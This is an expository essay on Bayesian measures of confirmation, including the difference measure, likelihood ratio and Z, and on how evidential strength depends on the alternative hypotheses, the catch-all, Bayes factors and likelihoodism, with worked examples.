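Franz Huber's argument for d is about what makes a theory worth having. A good theory should be probable, but it should also be informative, and these aims conflict because a theory that rules out more possibilities is more likely to be false. Huber measures the informativeness of H by P(not-H). The difference measure then has a neat interpretation, since

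d = P(H|E) − P(H) = P(H|E) + P(not-H) − 1

so d is the theory's probability on the evidence plus its informativeness, minus a constant. Suppose someone learns that a card is the jack of hearts. This proves that the card is a heart, that it is red, and that it is not the ace of spades. The value of d is 0.75 for the first claim, 0.50 for the second and 0.02 for the third, while l is infinite for all three. It seems reasonable to care more about having established the first.

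Huber turned this idea into a requirement called Continuity. As Brössel states it, a hypothesis that is more informative than another by some fixed amount should receive more confirmation as long as its posterior is not too far below the other's. The difference measure satisfies Continuity, but the likelihood ratio doesn't. It grows without limit as a posterior approaches 1, so a tiny advantage in probability near certainty can outweigh any advantage in informativeness. Measures that satisfy Continuity and some other conditions lead an inquirer to the most informative of the true theories.

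One reply is that this is advice about which theory to accept, and someone can value informative theories without thinking the evidence for them is stronger. The argument also doesn't single out d, since Carnap's relevance measure satisfies Continuity too.

### The aircraft and the gliders

The best-known objection to d comes from a 1995 article by the philosopher George Schlesinger. In one of his cases, experts think that a type of aircraft has a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection finds a structural flaw that raises the chance to one in a hundred. In the other, soldiers who land gliders behind enemy lines have a 26% chance of dying, and unusual weather raises it to 27%. Both probabilities rise by about one percentage point, so d counts the two pieces of evidence as about equally strong, but Schlesinger thought that the inspection was obviously much stronger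 evidence of a crash than the weather was of a death.

| Case | Change in probability | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inspection | 0.000000001 to 0.01 | just under 0.01 | 10 million | 10.1 million |
| Glider weather | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

By d, the inspection and the weather are practically equal as evidence, with the weather slightly stronger, which seems to count against d. But Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, replaces the second case with a soldier whose chance of dying rises from 1% to 99% because of extremely dangerous weather. Now the weather seems much stronger evidence than the inspection, and it is by d (0.98 against 0.01). The inspection is still stronger by r (10 million against 99) and by l (10.1 million against 9,801).

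Another defense of d is that the inspection and the original weather report are equally bad news for someone about to board, since each means one additional death per hundred trips. The aircraft case is shocking because of how wrong the experts were, and ratios measure that well. I see no contradiction in holding that the inspection was much more surprising and that both pieces of news should worry a passenger equally.

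### Arguments by elimination

In 2009 José Zalabardo argued for l by ruling out its rivals. Schlesinger's case rules out d, and the principle that a higher posterior means more confirmation rules out Nozick's difference between the likelihoods. To rule out r, Zalabardo compares two symptoms of asthma. Most people with asthma wheeze, and just as many have a dry cough, but the cough is far more common than wheezing among people without asthma, so wheezing is better evidence of asthma. Zalabardo then applies the same reasoning to two different diseases. If weight loss is as common in lung cancer as wheezing is in asthma, but has a higher rate of false positives, then wheezing should confirm asthma more than weight loss confirms lung cancer. The likelihood ratio always gives this result, but r does not always do so.

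The step from one disease to two is doubtful, because the diseases can have different priors. Roche gives an example in which each of two hypotheses makes its evidence certain, and the false-positive rates are 0.000005 and 0.00001. The first piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 200,000 and the second has a ratio of 100,000. But the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.99 to nearly 1, while that of the second rises from about 0.05 to nearly 1, so it isn't absurd to say that the second received more support.

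Glass and McCartney noticed a similar tension within Zalabardo's own argument. They compare a rise in probability from 2/3 to 76/77 with a rise from 1/10 to 19/25. The likelihood ratio is higher for the first (38 against 28.5), but the relative increase in probability, which seemed so important in the aircraft example, is far larger for the second. They therefore replace Zalabardo's condition with a weaker one that holds the evidence fixed. When two hypotheses make the same evidence equally probable, that evidence should confirm more strongly the hypothesis whose falsity would make it less probable. This weaker condition still rules out r, and it is a special case of a principle that Joyce considers essential to any Bayesian account of evidence.

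The weaker condition does not rule out d, however. Glass and McCartney still need the aircraft and glider examples to do that, so their case against d is only as strong as Schlesinger's intuition.

In a reply to them, Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, first repairs a small gap. If the evidence is impossible under both hypotheses, l is 0 for each, whatever the false-positive rates, so the condition must exclude this case. Roche then asks what "increase in probability" means. It could be the distance to the posterior from the prior, or from P(H|not-E), the probability H would have if the evidence had gone the other way. In each case one can measure either the absolute distance or the distance relative to how far the probability could have gone. Roche argues that l is a poor measure on all four interpretations:

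- For absolute distance from the prior, compare proving a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 and proving one with a probability of 0.99. The first distance is 99 times as long, but l is infinite for both.
- For absolute distance from P(H|not-E), the same numbers cause the same problem.
- For relative distance from the prior, compare a rise from 0.01 to 0.99 with a rise from about 0.0000004 to 0.01. The first covers almost all the available distance and the second about a hundredth of it. Yet l is 9,801 for the first and about 23,600 for the second.
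- For relative distance from P(H|not-E), take two hypotheses that each have a probability of 0.99 given E and 0.01 given not-E. The distances are equal, but with priors of 0.02 and 0.03, l is 4,851 for one and 3,201 for the other.

This does not refute l. Someone could measure distance in log-odds, where certainty is infinitely far away and 0.0000004 is farther from 0.01 than 0.01 is from 0.99. Roche allows for such a fifth interpretation. But a defender of l would have to explain why odds are the right scale, because the ordinary idea of making something more probable does not determine which scale to use.

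### The analogy with entailment

Z's supporters take the comparison with deductive logic further than Logicality does. The two axioms that single out Z belong to a broader principle from Crupi and colleagues, which covers all seven ways of negating the evidence, negating the hypothesis, swapping the two or combining these steps. Under this principle, degrees of confirmation should stay equal in size exactly when logic guarantees that an entailment (for confirming evidence) or a refutation (for disconfirming evidence) carries over. Z satisfies the principle, and none of the eight older measures the group examined does.

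They try to show that the principle is plausible even without certainty. Suppose one device reports whether a card is a jack, another whether it is a face card, and a third whether it is an ace, each with 95% accuracy. The report "jack" seems to support the report "face card" more than "face card" supports "jack". But the reports "ace" and "face card" are almost incompatible, and they seem to count against each other equally. If the devices err independently, the numbers are as follows.

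| Evidence | Hypothesis | d | l | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a jack | Report of a face card | 0.40 | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| Report of a face card | Report of a jack | 0.19 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| Report of an ace | Report of a face card | −0.12 | 0.46 | −0.47 |
| Report of a face card | Report of an ace | −0.06 | 0.50 | −0.47 |

All three measures handle the jack, but only Z gives equal values for the ace. Glass and McCartney reply that l already agrees with logic in the extreme cases, where the evidence proves or refutes a hypothesis, and that this may be all the analogy requires. I find this persuasive, because logic doesn't cover reports that are 95% accurate, and the difference between 0.46 and 0.50 doesn't trouble me much. Glass and McCartney also point out that Z gets Schlesinger's case "wrong", giving 0.010 for the aircraft and 0.014 for the gliders.

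Z's treatment of irrelevant conjunctions, which Brössel criticises, can also count in its favour. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, examine the same cases, in which the evidence disconfirms the hypothesis. With d or l, someone can reduce the disconfirmation of a theory by adding an irrelevant claim to it, which seems too easy. It may be a matter of taste which measure is defective here.

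Independent evidence is a bigger problem, and Fitelson raises it against Z in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021). The difficulty is easy to see from the formula. For confirming evidence with a likelihood ratio of L and a prior of p,

Z = p(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1))

so for a fixed L, Z increases with the prior. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 has a Z of 0.008 at a prior of 0.001, 0.80 at 0.5, and 0.89 at 0.99. People who were already confident would therefore get a higher score from the same test than people who had doubts.

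Suppose also that a six from the suspect die doubles the odds that it is loaded, and that an independent report from the manufacturer halves them. Starting from 1/2, the six raises the probability to 2/3 and the report brings it back to 1/2. Z is 1/3 for the six and −1/4 for the report. If the report comes first, Z is −1/3 for the report and 1/4 for the six. The two pieces of evidence cancel, yet Z has a larger absolute value for whichever comes first. Under d and the logarithm of l, they have equal and opposite values in either order.

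### Experiments on judged impact

Many of these arguments depend on what seems obvious, so it helps to know what people other than philosophers think. Tentori and colleagues presented 26 participants with an urn chosen at random from two. Urn A had 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B had 15 black and 25 white. The experimenters drew ten balls without replacement, and after each draw the participants judged its impact on the hypothesis that the urn was A and on the hypothesis that it was B. Crupi and colleagues later used these data to test Z against the older measures. They calculated the correlation between each participant's judgments and each measure's predictions, then averaged the correlations across participants.

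| Predictor | Average correlation, urn A | Average correlation, urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim (same order as l) | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Nozick's measure | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Probability ratio | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| d | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The posterior was the worst predictor, so the participants seem to have distinguished how much a draw mattered from how probable the hypothesis had become. Z predicted better than d for 21 of the 26 people. Its small lead over the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure was statistically unreliable for urn A and borderline for urn B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 2014 study by Rusconi and colleagues in which Z matched people's judgments of the usefulness of evidence better than a measure from the same family as l.

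These results count against the claim that d captures the ordinary notion of evidential impact. But the experiment was small, and both hypotheses started at even odds, so it doesn't show what people would say about one-in-a-billion risks. Participants might also have given answers closer to d if they had been asked how much a draw had changed their confidence.

Even a perfect fit with people's judgments wouldn't show that a measure was correct. Nozick's measure did almost as well as the leaders, although it can give a lower score to the evidence that leads to the higher posterior. People get many probability problems wrong, and nobody revises the probability calculus to match their answers. Crupi and colleagues acknowledge that people often depart from Bayesian standards, and they don't claim that anyone calculates Z in their head. But if a philosopher rejects a measure because its ranking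 is "intuitively" wrong, the data can test whether other people share that intuition.

### More than one notion of support

Perhaps the search for a single measure is a mistake. Brössel shows that no measure, whether or not it is on his list, can validate all four of the Bayesian arguments he considers, because Logicality and Continuity contradict each other. If the evidence proves two hypotheses, one more informative than the other, Logicality requires the maximum score for both, while Continuity requires a higher score for the more informative one.

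| Requirement | d | l | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant conjunct weakens confirmation | yes | yes | yes |
| An irrelevant conjunct weakens disconfirmation | yes | yes | no |
| A higher posterior means more confirmation | yes | yes | yes |
| Proof receives the maximum score (Logicality) | no | yes | yes |
| Informative hypotheses receive more credit (Continuity) | yes | no | no |

Anyone who insists on one measure has to give up one of the arguments, and on this list d and l tie for requiring the fewest to be given up. The alternative is pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate notions of evidential support. Alan Hájek and James Joyce suggest that the measures capture "distinct, complementary notions of evidential support". Carnap had observed that scientists sometimes argue for years over rival definitions before realising that they were defining different things.

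Roche distinguishes two such notions. The measures d and r capture the increase in a hypothesis's probability, while l measures what Roche calls "partial discrimination" between the hypothesis and its negation. Suppose two tests for different diseases each detect every case, but one gives a false positive for one healthy person in twenty and the other for one in ten. The first is clearly the better test, even if its disease is already so probable that a positive result hardly raises its probability.

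Joyce makes a similar distinction between d and another measure, s = P(H|E) − P(H|not-E), which compares the posterior with what it would have been if E had been false. Since d = P(not-E) × s, d must be small when E was almost certain to happen, but s can still be large. For the engineers' negative result, d is 0.245 and s is 0.845, because a failure would have reduced the probability of safety to 0. Joyce sees no need to choose between the measures. It seems useful to be able to say both that the engineers learned a moderate amount and that the probability of safety depended heavily on the outcome.

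But pluralism can become an excuse for picking whichever number looks best. Brössel says that pluralists must show that confirmation theory needs more than one notion, and must provide criteria for excluding measures that capture nothing important. I think they can meet the first demand, because the quality of a test differs from the change in someone's opinion, and people have good reasons to care about both. The second demand is harder to meet, as Z illustrates. "The share of doubt removed" is easy to understand, but it is less clear what anyone needs it for once they have the prior and the posterior.

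For a safety claim, the most useful figure to pass on is usually l, along with the assumptions behind it. Suppose a regulator gives the engineers' system only a 0.2 probability of being safe, but agrees with them about how each fault would affect the tests and that the detectable fault is three times as probable as the hidden one. The regulator can multiply their own odds by the engineers' likelihood ratio of 3.6 and reach a probability of about 0.48. Adding the engineers' d of 0.245 would wrongly give 0.445. But if the regulator thinks the two faults are equally probable, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.

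## Why does the strength of the evidence change with the alternative?

The likelihood ratio fell from the engineers' 3.6 to 2 when the regulator judged the two faults equally probable. The regulator and the engineers agreed about how often each kind of system would pass the tests. But the probability that a system passes if it is "not safe" is an average over the two faults, weighted by how probable each one is, and the regulator used different weights.

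### The likelihood of a negation

Suppose that if H is false, exactly one of its rivals A1, A2, …, An is true. The likelihood of not-H is then

P(E|not-H) = [P(A1) × P(E|A1) + … + P(An) × P(E|An)] / [P(A1) + … + P(An)]

This is a weighted average of the rivals' likelihoods, in which each rival's weight is its share of the probability that H is false. For the engineers, the detectable fault has three quarters of that probability and the hidden fault has one quarter, so

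P(N|not-S) = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275

The prior of H does not appear in the formula. If the probability of safety were 0.2 instead of 0.6, with 0.6 for the detectable fault and 0.2 for the hidden one, the faults' shares would still be three quarters and one quarter, and l would still be 3.64. So two people can disagree widely about how likely a system is to be safe and still agree on l. But they must agree on how probable the rivals are relative to one another, so l still depends on priors.

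The pairwise likelihood ratio for safety is 1/0.05 = 20 against the detectable fault and 1/0.95, or about 1.05, against the hidden fault. The ratio against "not safe" has to lie between these, but it is much lower than their weighted average of about 15.3. This is because the averaging happens in the denominator, so the reciprocals of the ratios are what combine:

1/l = 0.75/20 + 0.25/1.05 ≈ 0.275

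A fairly improbable rival can therefore keep l low if it predicts the evidence almost as well as H does. The hidden fault has a quarter of the weight here but contributes 86% of the total.

If the engineers swap the priors of the two faults and leave safety at 0.6, the likelihood of a negative result under "not safe" rises to 0.725 and l falls to 1.38. The table shows the results for other divisions of the remaining 0.4.

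| Hidden fault's share of "not safe" | P(N\|not-S) | l | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.368 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.315 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 3.64 | 0.245 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 1.38 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.012 |

The difference measure d also changes, even though the alternative doesn't appear in its formula. The posterior depends on P(N), which is an average over all the hypotheses, including the rivals. Swapping the priors of the faults raises P(N) from 0.71 to 0.89, which lowers the posterior probability of safety to 0.674 and d from 0.245 to 0.074. The probability ratio r falls from 1.41 to 1.12 for the same reason.

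The choice of alternative makes an even bigger difference if the engineers consider only one alternative at a time. Suppose they set the hidden fault aside and rescale the other two priors to add up to 1. The probability of safety then rises from 0.667 to 0.976, so d is 0.309. If they set the detectable fault aside instead, it rises from 0.857 to 0.863, so d is about 0.006. The engineers could therefore correctly report that the same test campaign raised the probability of safety by 31 percentage points or by less than one, depending on which alternative they considered.

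### When the direction changes too

A safe system always passes, so no rival hypothesis can make the engineers' negative result more probable than safety does. When a hypothesis does not guarantee the evidence, the same evidence can favour it over one alternative and count against it relative to another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) has an example in which a coin lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. The pairwise likelihood ratio for a fair coin against one that lands heads three quarters of the time is about 0.000056. Even if the fair coin was 100 times as plausible beforehand, it ends up less than a hundredth as plausible as the biased one. But the same tosses favour the fair coin by a factor of about 57,600 over a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time. Whether they are strong evidence for or against fairness therefore depends on the alternative.

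Evidence can confirm two hypotheses to different degrees even when both predict it equally well, because their negations differ. The engineers' "safe" divides into "safe by design", with a prior of 0.5, and "safe by luck", with a prior of 0.1. A negative result is certain under both.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe by design | 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.204 | 1.41 | 2.38 |
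| Safe by luck | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.041 | 1.41 | 1.48 |

The likelihood ratio is lower for "safe by luck" because more than half of its negation consists of "safe by design", which predicted the result just as well. Only r gives the two hypotheses equal scores, as the law of likelihood requires. A good argument for equal scores is that the negative result can't change the odds between good design and good luck, so any difference in their final probabilities must come from earlier information. But someone might equally want to know how well the evidence separates each hypothesis from everything else, and then the scores should differ. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, finds no compelling Bayesian argument either way. Moreover, r removes the alternative's influence only from the comparison between the two hypotheses. Their shared value of 1.41 would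 still fall to 1.12 if the faults swapped priors.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

We can rarely list every alternative to a scientific theory, as we could in the examples so far. The engineers stipulated that there were only two kinds of fault, and Good stipulated that the die was either fair or loaded in one particular way.

During the solar eclipse of 1919, British astronomers, including Arthur Eddington, photographed stars near the Sun to see whether its gravity bent their light. General relativity predicted a deflection of about 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, while a Newtonian calculation gave about half that, 0.87. The expeditions took several sets of photographs, and physicists and historians still argue about how accurate the measurements were. To make the pairwise ratios easy to calculate, suppose there was a single measurement of 1.6 arcseconds, with normally distributed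 errors and a standard error of 0.3.

| Rival to general relativity | Predicted deflection | Ratio in favour of general relativity |
|---|---|---|
| No bending of light | 0 | about 1.3 million |
| Newtonian calculation | 0.87 | about 17 |
| An unknown theory | 1.6 | about 0.9 |

To measure the strength of the evidence for general relativity, l requires the probability of the measured deflection of light if general relativity is *false*. That supposition doesn't predict any particular deflection, because it is true if Newton was right, if light doesn't bend at all, or if the correct theory is one that no physicist has ever imagined. It is therefore hard to say how confident anyone should be of a particular result if general relativity is false. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, uses general relativity to make this point about the catch-all, the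 negation of a hypothesis treated as a single hypothesis.

To use the formula for P(E|not-H), someone would have to list the possible theories of gravity, work out what each predicts, and say how plausible each is relative to the others, and they can't do any of this for a theory no one has thought of.

The history of physics suggests that this is a real problem. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests before anyone had thought of general relativity. With a few exceptions, such as the orbit of Mercury, general relativity would have predicted the same results to within the accuracy of the instruments. Those successes were therefore almost no evidence for Newton's theory over general relativity, which had always been one of the possibilities included in "Newton is wrong". How much this should have lowered l depends on general relativity's share of the probability of "Newton is wrong",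 and nobody in 1800 could have assigned general relativity a probability.

The difference measure has the same problem because it needs P(E). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one can calculate P(E) precisely while some of the alternatives remain undiscovered, though they can set limits on it. Suppose the engineers were sure that the prior probability of safety was 0.6 and that a safe system always passes, but knew nothing about how unsafe systems behave. P(N) could then be anywhere from 0.6, if every unsafe system fails and the negative result proves safety, to 1, if every unsafe system passes and the result is worthless. As a result, d could be anything from 0 to 0.4 and l anything from 1 to infinity.

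### A reserve for the unknown

One Bayesian reply is to list the unknown theories as a single entry. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage debated this in a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. Barnard said that we should always allow for a hypothesis we haven't thought of yet, but that we then lose the total by which we divide to get probabilities. He thought probability then had no advantage over likelihood. Savage replied that we can always complete the list with "something else", and that a person will in principle have probabilities given "something else" just as they do given any other hypothesis.

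Savage is right that the mathematics allows it. The trouble is that the reserve needs two numbers, its prior and its likelihood, and evidence about the known rivals doesn't settle either. Suppose the engineers leave safety at 0.6 and reserve part of the remaining 0.4 for faults they haven't imagined, keeping the known detectable and hidden faults in their ratio of three to one. If k is the reserve's share of "not safe" and x is the probability that a system with an unimagined fault would pass, then

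P(N|not-S) = (1 − k) × 0.275 + k × x

They have no tests of unimagined faults, so x could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Prior of the reserve | l if x = 1 | l if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 7.3 |

The engineers can report a useful range if the reserve is small. If it is as large as 0.2, they can say that the evidence supports safety, but little about how strongly. They could narrow the range by arguing that new faults tend to resemble old ones. That may be reasonable in a mature field, but it is less so for a new kind of system, where people know least about what could go wrong.

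According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the likelihood of a catch-all generally lacks the objectivity of the likelihoods of concrete hypotheses, but the catch-all's influence should diminish over time. When someone formulates a new theory, they "peel" it off the catch-all and subtract its prior from the catch-all's prior. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Before the discovery, a doctor could only attribute a patient's symptoms to some unknown disease. Afterwards, the new disease is a specific hypothesis with its own likelihood, and the catch-all covers the remaining possibilities.

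This can change the strength of evidence collected long ago. Suppose the engineers reserved 0.05 for unimagined faults and guessed that a system with one would pass the tests 27.5% of the time, the same as for the mixture of known faults, so l stayed at 3.64. Later, one of them thinks of a timing fault. They decide that it should have had 0.03 of the reserve, and that a system with this fault would pass 90% of the time. If they keep their old guess for the remaining 0.02, l falls to about 3.1, although the test results have not changed.

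The discovery also shows that the engineers' old guess of 0.275 for the average likelihood across the reserve was too low. The timing fault accounts for three fifths of the reserve, so it alone contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the average. Conditionalising on test results would not have corrected the guess, because the engineers found the error by thinking of a new possibility. A surprising fault may also give them reason to enlarge the reserve for further surprises, which would increase the influence of the catch-all.

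### Keeping to a list

The other Bayesian reply is to compare only hypotheses that someone has formulated. Titelbaum notes that the difficulty with the catch-all goes away when a hypothesis belongs to a finite set of alternatives, one of which must be true. Each alternative then has its own likelihood, and Bayes' theorem needs only these likelihoods and the priors. For instance, if an urn contains ten balls, all of them black or white and at least one of each colour, there are exactly nine possible hypotheses about the number of black balls.

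When the list is incomplete, it is still possible to compare the hypotheses on it two at a time:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

Comparing two specific theories requires neither P(E) nor the likelihood of the catch-all. Astronomers who considered general relativity and the Newtonian calculation equally plausible before the simplified eclipse measurement can conclude from it that general relativity is now 17 times as plausible, without saying how probable either theory is. Likelihoodists go further and refuse to measure the strength of evidence for a theory relative to a catch-all.

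However, we can learn very little from this result about whether H is true. General relativity could be 17 times as probable as its Newtonian rival with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, or of 0.0017 and 0.0001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a pairwise ratio does limit how probable the losing hypothesis can be. If H2 is only one seventeenth as probable as H1, its probability can't exceed one seventeenth. Pairwise comparisons can therefore show that a theory is improbable, but showing that its rival is probable also requires ruling out the other alternatives.

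People can also renormalise the priors so that those of the listed hypotheses add up to 1, but every probability is then conditional on one of these hypotheses being true. The engineers' 0.845 is the probability that the system is safe, *given* that it is safe or has one of the two faults they thought of. People can easily omit this condition when they quote the number elsewhere.

A list of hypotheses can also leave out the most obvious explanation of the data. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, imagine a sequence of twelve results, 010101010101. Suppose an analyst considers only hypotheses on which the results are independent and each has the same chance of being a 1. Half the results are 1s, so a chance of one half fits them best, and the analyst reports evidence for it. But that hypothesis gives this exact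 sequence a probability of only 1/4,096. The analyst did not consider the hypothesis that the results strictly alternate, with either digit equally likely to come first, which gives the sequence a probability of 1/2, or 2,048 times as high.

A hypothesis needs more than a good fit to the data to be worth adding to the comparison. Anyone can invent a hypothesis that makes the observed results certain, such as that a demon decided to produce exactly this sequence. Its likelihood is 1, higher than that of any serious theory that leaves the results partly to chance. Only a low prior keeps it from ending up more probable than those theories, so even a Bayesian who prefers pairwise comparisons has to make some judgments about which rivals are plausible.

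### Bayes factors and composite hypotheses

The same problem arises in statistics for hypotheses that seem definite. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If each hypothesis specifies a single probability for every possible result, the Bayes factor is the pairwise likelihood ratio. But researchers often want to compare "the coin is fair" with "the coin is biased towards heads", or "the drug has no effect" with "the drug has some effect". The second hypothesis in each pair is composite, meaning that it covers many possible biases or effect sizes.

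Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses, and that a biased coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time. The probability of any particular sequence with 6 heads is 0.000977 for a fair coin, 0.001194 for a 60% coin and 0.000053 for a 90% coin. The probability of the sequence if the coin is biased is a weighted average of the last two figures, so it depends on the weight given to each bias.

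| Weight on a 60% chance of heads | Weight on a 90% chance of heads | Bayes factor for "fair" against "biased" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.84 |

The six heads are slight evidence against fairness if a biased coin would probably have a slight bias, and moderate evidence for it if a biased coin would probably have a strong one. If the alternative instead gives equal weight to every chance of heads from 0 to 1, the Bayes factor for fairness is 2.26. As with l, these calculations depend on the prior over chances of heads within the alternative, not on a prior for fairness itself.

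With a continuous quantity, the effect of the spread can be enormous. Suppose a study estimates a drug's effect at two standard errors from zero, roughly where a conventional significance test would reject the hypothesis of no effect. Let the alternative be that the true effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of t standard errors. If there is no effect, the estimate has a variance of 1, and under the alternative it has a variance of 1 + t². Dividing one normal density by the other gives the Bayes factor in favour of no effect:

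√(1 + t²) × exp[−2t² / (1 + t²)]

The Bayes factor in favor of no effect is about 0.52 when t, the width of the prior under the alternative, is 1. It rises to 1.4 when t is 10, 13.5 when t is 100, and 135 when t is 1,000. The same estimate goes from weak evidence for an effect to strong evidence against one. This happens because a very wide alternative puts most of its weight on huge effects, which would have made an estimate this close to zero very unlikely. So an analyst who picks a wide prior to seem neutral is in fact favoring the hypothesis of no effect.

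### What to report

Morey and colleagues accept that Bayes factors depend on the alternative, and argue that they should. In their view, evidence is always relative, because data support a hypothesis only if its rivals predict them less well. They illustrate this with toast that falls 50 times and lands butter-side down 30 times. The Bayes factor for "toast tends to land butter-side down" is about 1.6 against "toast is unbiased" and 9.8 against "toast tends to land butter-side up". Both values are correct because each compares the hypothesis with a different alternative.

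In their more realistic example, two research teams want to know whether men and women have the same average working memory ability. Both teams analyse the same data, in which women do better by 0.2 standard deviations. Team A's alternative is a single-peaked distribution centred on no difference. Team B thinks that if there is a difference, it is probably moderate, so its alternative has two peaks, one on either side of zero. Team A finds that the data favour equality by a factor of about 3.0 and Team B by a factor of about 4.0.

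Morey and colleagues don't think either team made a mistake. Each team interpreted "men and women differ" in good faith, but they arrived at slightly different hypotheses. Morey and colleagues compare this to the ordinary variation in how laboratories design experiments, and conclude that the results are interpretable as long as the choices are transparent. They also conclude that nobody can test the bare claim that "there is some difference", because it makes no definite predictions until someone says how probable differences of various sizes would be.

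This seems right, but the two teams chose fairly similar alternatives. When reasonable choices give Bayes factors of 0.52 and 13.5, readers can see from transparent reporting why the numbers differ, but they must still decide which alternative deserves attention. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that this decision can be hard. They reject "non-informative" priors, which may not even give the data a well-defined probability, and they admit that a scientist may be unable to choose meaningful priors for a model with hundreds of parameters.

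Statisticians can at least show how much the choice of alternative matters. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary the prior under the alternative and recalculate the Bayes factor. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) reports that guidelines regularly emphasise this practice. Statisticians can also report a Bayes factor function, which centres the alternative on each of a range of effect sizes and gives a curve of Bayes factors, as described in *Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025). *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) notes that the curve still depends on the analyst's chosen class of priors.

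For the coin that landed heads 6 times in 10, the likelihood ratio in favour of fairness is about 0.82 against a 60% chance of heads, 1.02 against 70%, 2.3 against 80% and 18.4 against 90%. The tosses count heavily against a strong bias but are almost no evidence for or against a slight one. A single Bayes factor for "fair against biased" would hide this difference.

Researchers who use Bayes factors don't always realise that they need to know the alternative hypothesis. Wong et al. (2022) surveyed 108 psychologists, methodologists and applied researchers in other fields, and considered two misinterpretations especially worrying: reading the Bayes factor as the posterior odds of the hypothesis, and overlooking that it measures relative evidence. An engineer who reports "a likelihood ratio of 20 for safety" without adding "against the detectable fault" makes both mistakes more likely.

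## Can evidence favour one hypothesis over another without regard to the rest?

When an engineer reports a likelihood ratio of 20 for safety against the detectable fault, the number depends only on the likelihoods of those two hypotheses. The hidden fault, the priors and any faults nobody has imagined don't affect it. Bayesians treat the ratio as one step in a longer calculation. Likelihoodists think the calculation can stop there, because in their view evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another.

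Likelihoodism takes its central principle, the law of likelihood, from the philosopher Ian Hacking's *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). E favours H1 over H2 under this law exactly when P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2), and the ratio of the two likelihoods is the degree of favouring. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards and the statistician Richard Royall built methods of data analysis on this law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists also insist that the likelihoods be completely objective. Titelbaum quotes Sober's example of an objective probability, in which a geneticist gives the child of two Aa parents a probability of 1/2 of also having the genotype Aa. That figure follows from Mendel's theory, whatever the geneticist feels, but the bare claim that Mendel was wrong doesn't imply any particular probability.

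Sober defended a broader version of this idea in 1990, which he called contrastive empiricism. He argued that a theory is always tested against a rival, and that observations can separate two theories only if the theories give those observations different probabilities. An experiment can therefore favour one theory about invisible particles over another, but no experiment can favour either theory over the hypothesis that a demon is producing exactly the observations that theory predicts.

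### A positive test and a trick deck

Royall's standard example is a diagnostic test that comes back positive for 95% of people with a disease and 2% of people without it. A positive result favours disease over no disease by a factor of 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Royall separates three questions a doctor might ask about the result: what to believe, what to do, and what it shows about one hypothesis as against another. The ratio is enough to answer only the third, and it is the same for every patient. What to believe also depends on how common the disease is: if one person in a thousand has it, a patient with a positive result has a 4.5% chance of having it, and if one in ten has it, the chance is 84%. Whether to treat the patient depends as well on the dangers of the disease and the treatment.

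A Bayesian can agree with all of this. "Disease" and "no disease" cover every possibility, so 47.5 is also the value of l. The disagreement begins when there are more than two hypotheses.

In another of Royall's examples, someone shuffles a deck of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. The probability of drawing this card is 1/52 if the deck is ordinary and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. By the law of likelihood, the ace favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. This bothers many commentators, since any card would favour some trick deck over an ordinary one.

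Titelbaum gives two replies on the likelihoodist's behalf. First, the law doesn't imply that the ace counts against the ordinary deck as such, and the same ace favours the ordinary deck over a deck of 52 kings of spades. Second, people stay confident that the deck is ordinary because they know that trick decks are rare, which is a good reason for the belief but is separate from the evidence the card provides.

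In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Deborah Mayo, a philosopher who defends frequentist statistics, rejects this appeal to belief. Whatever card is drawn from an ordinary deck, the draw favours a trick deck consisting entirely of that card over the ordinary deck by a factor of 52. It seems strange to call this evidence when an ordinary deck was certain to produce such a result.

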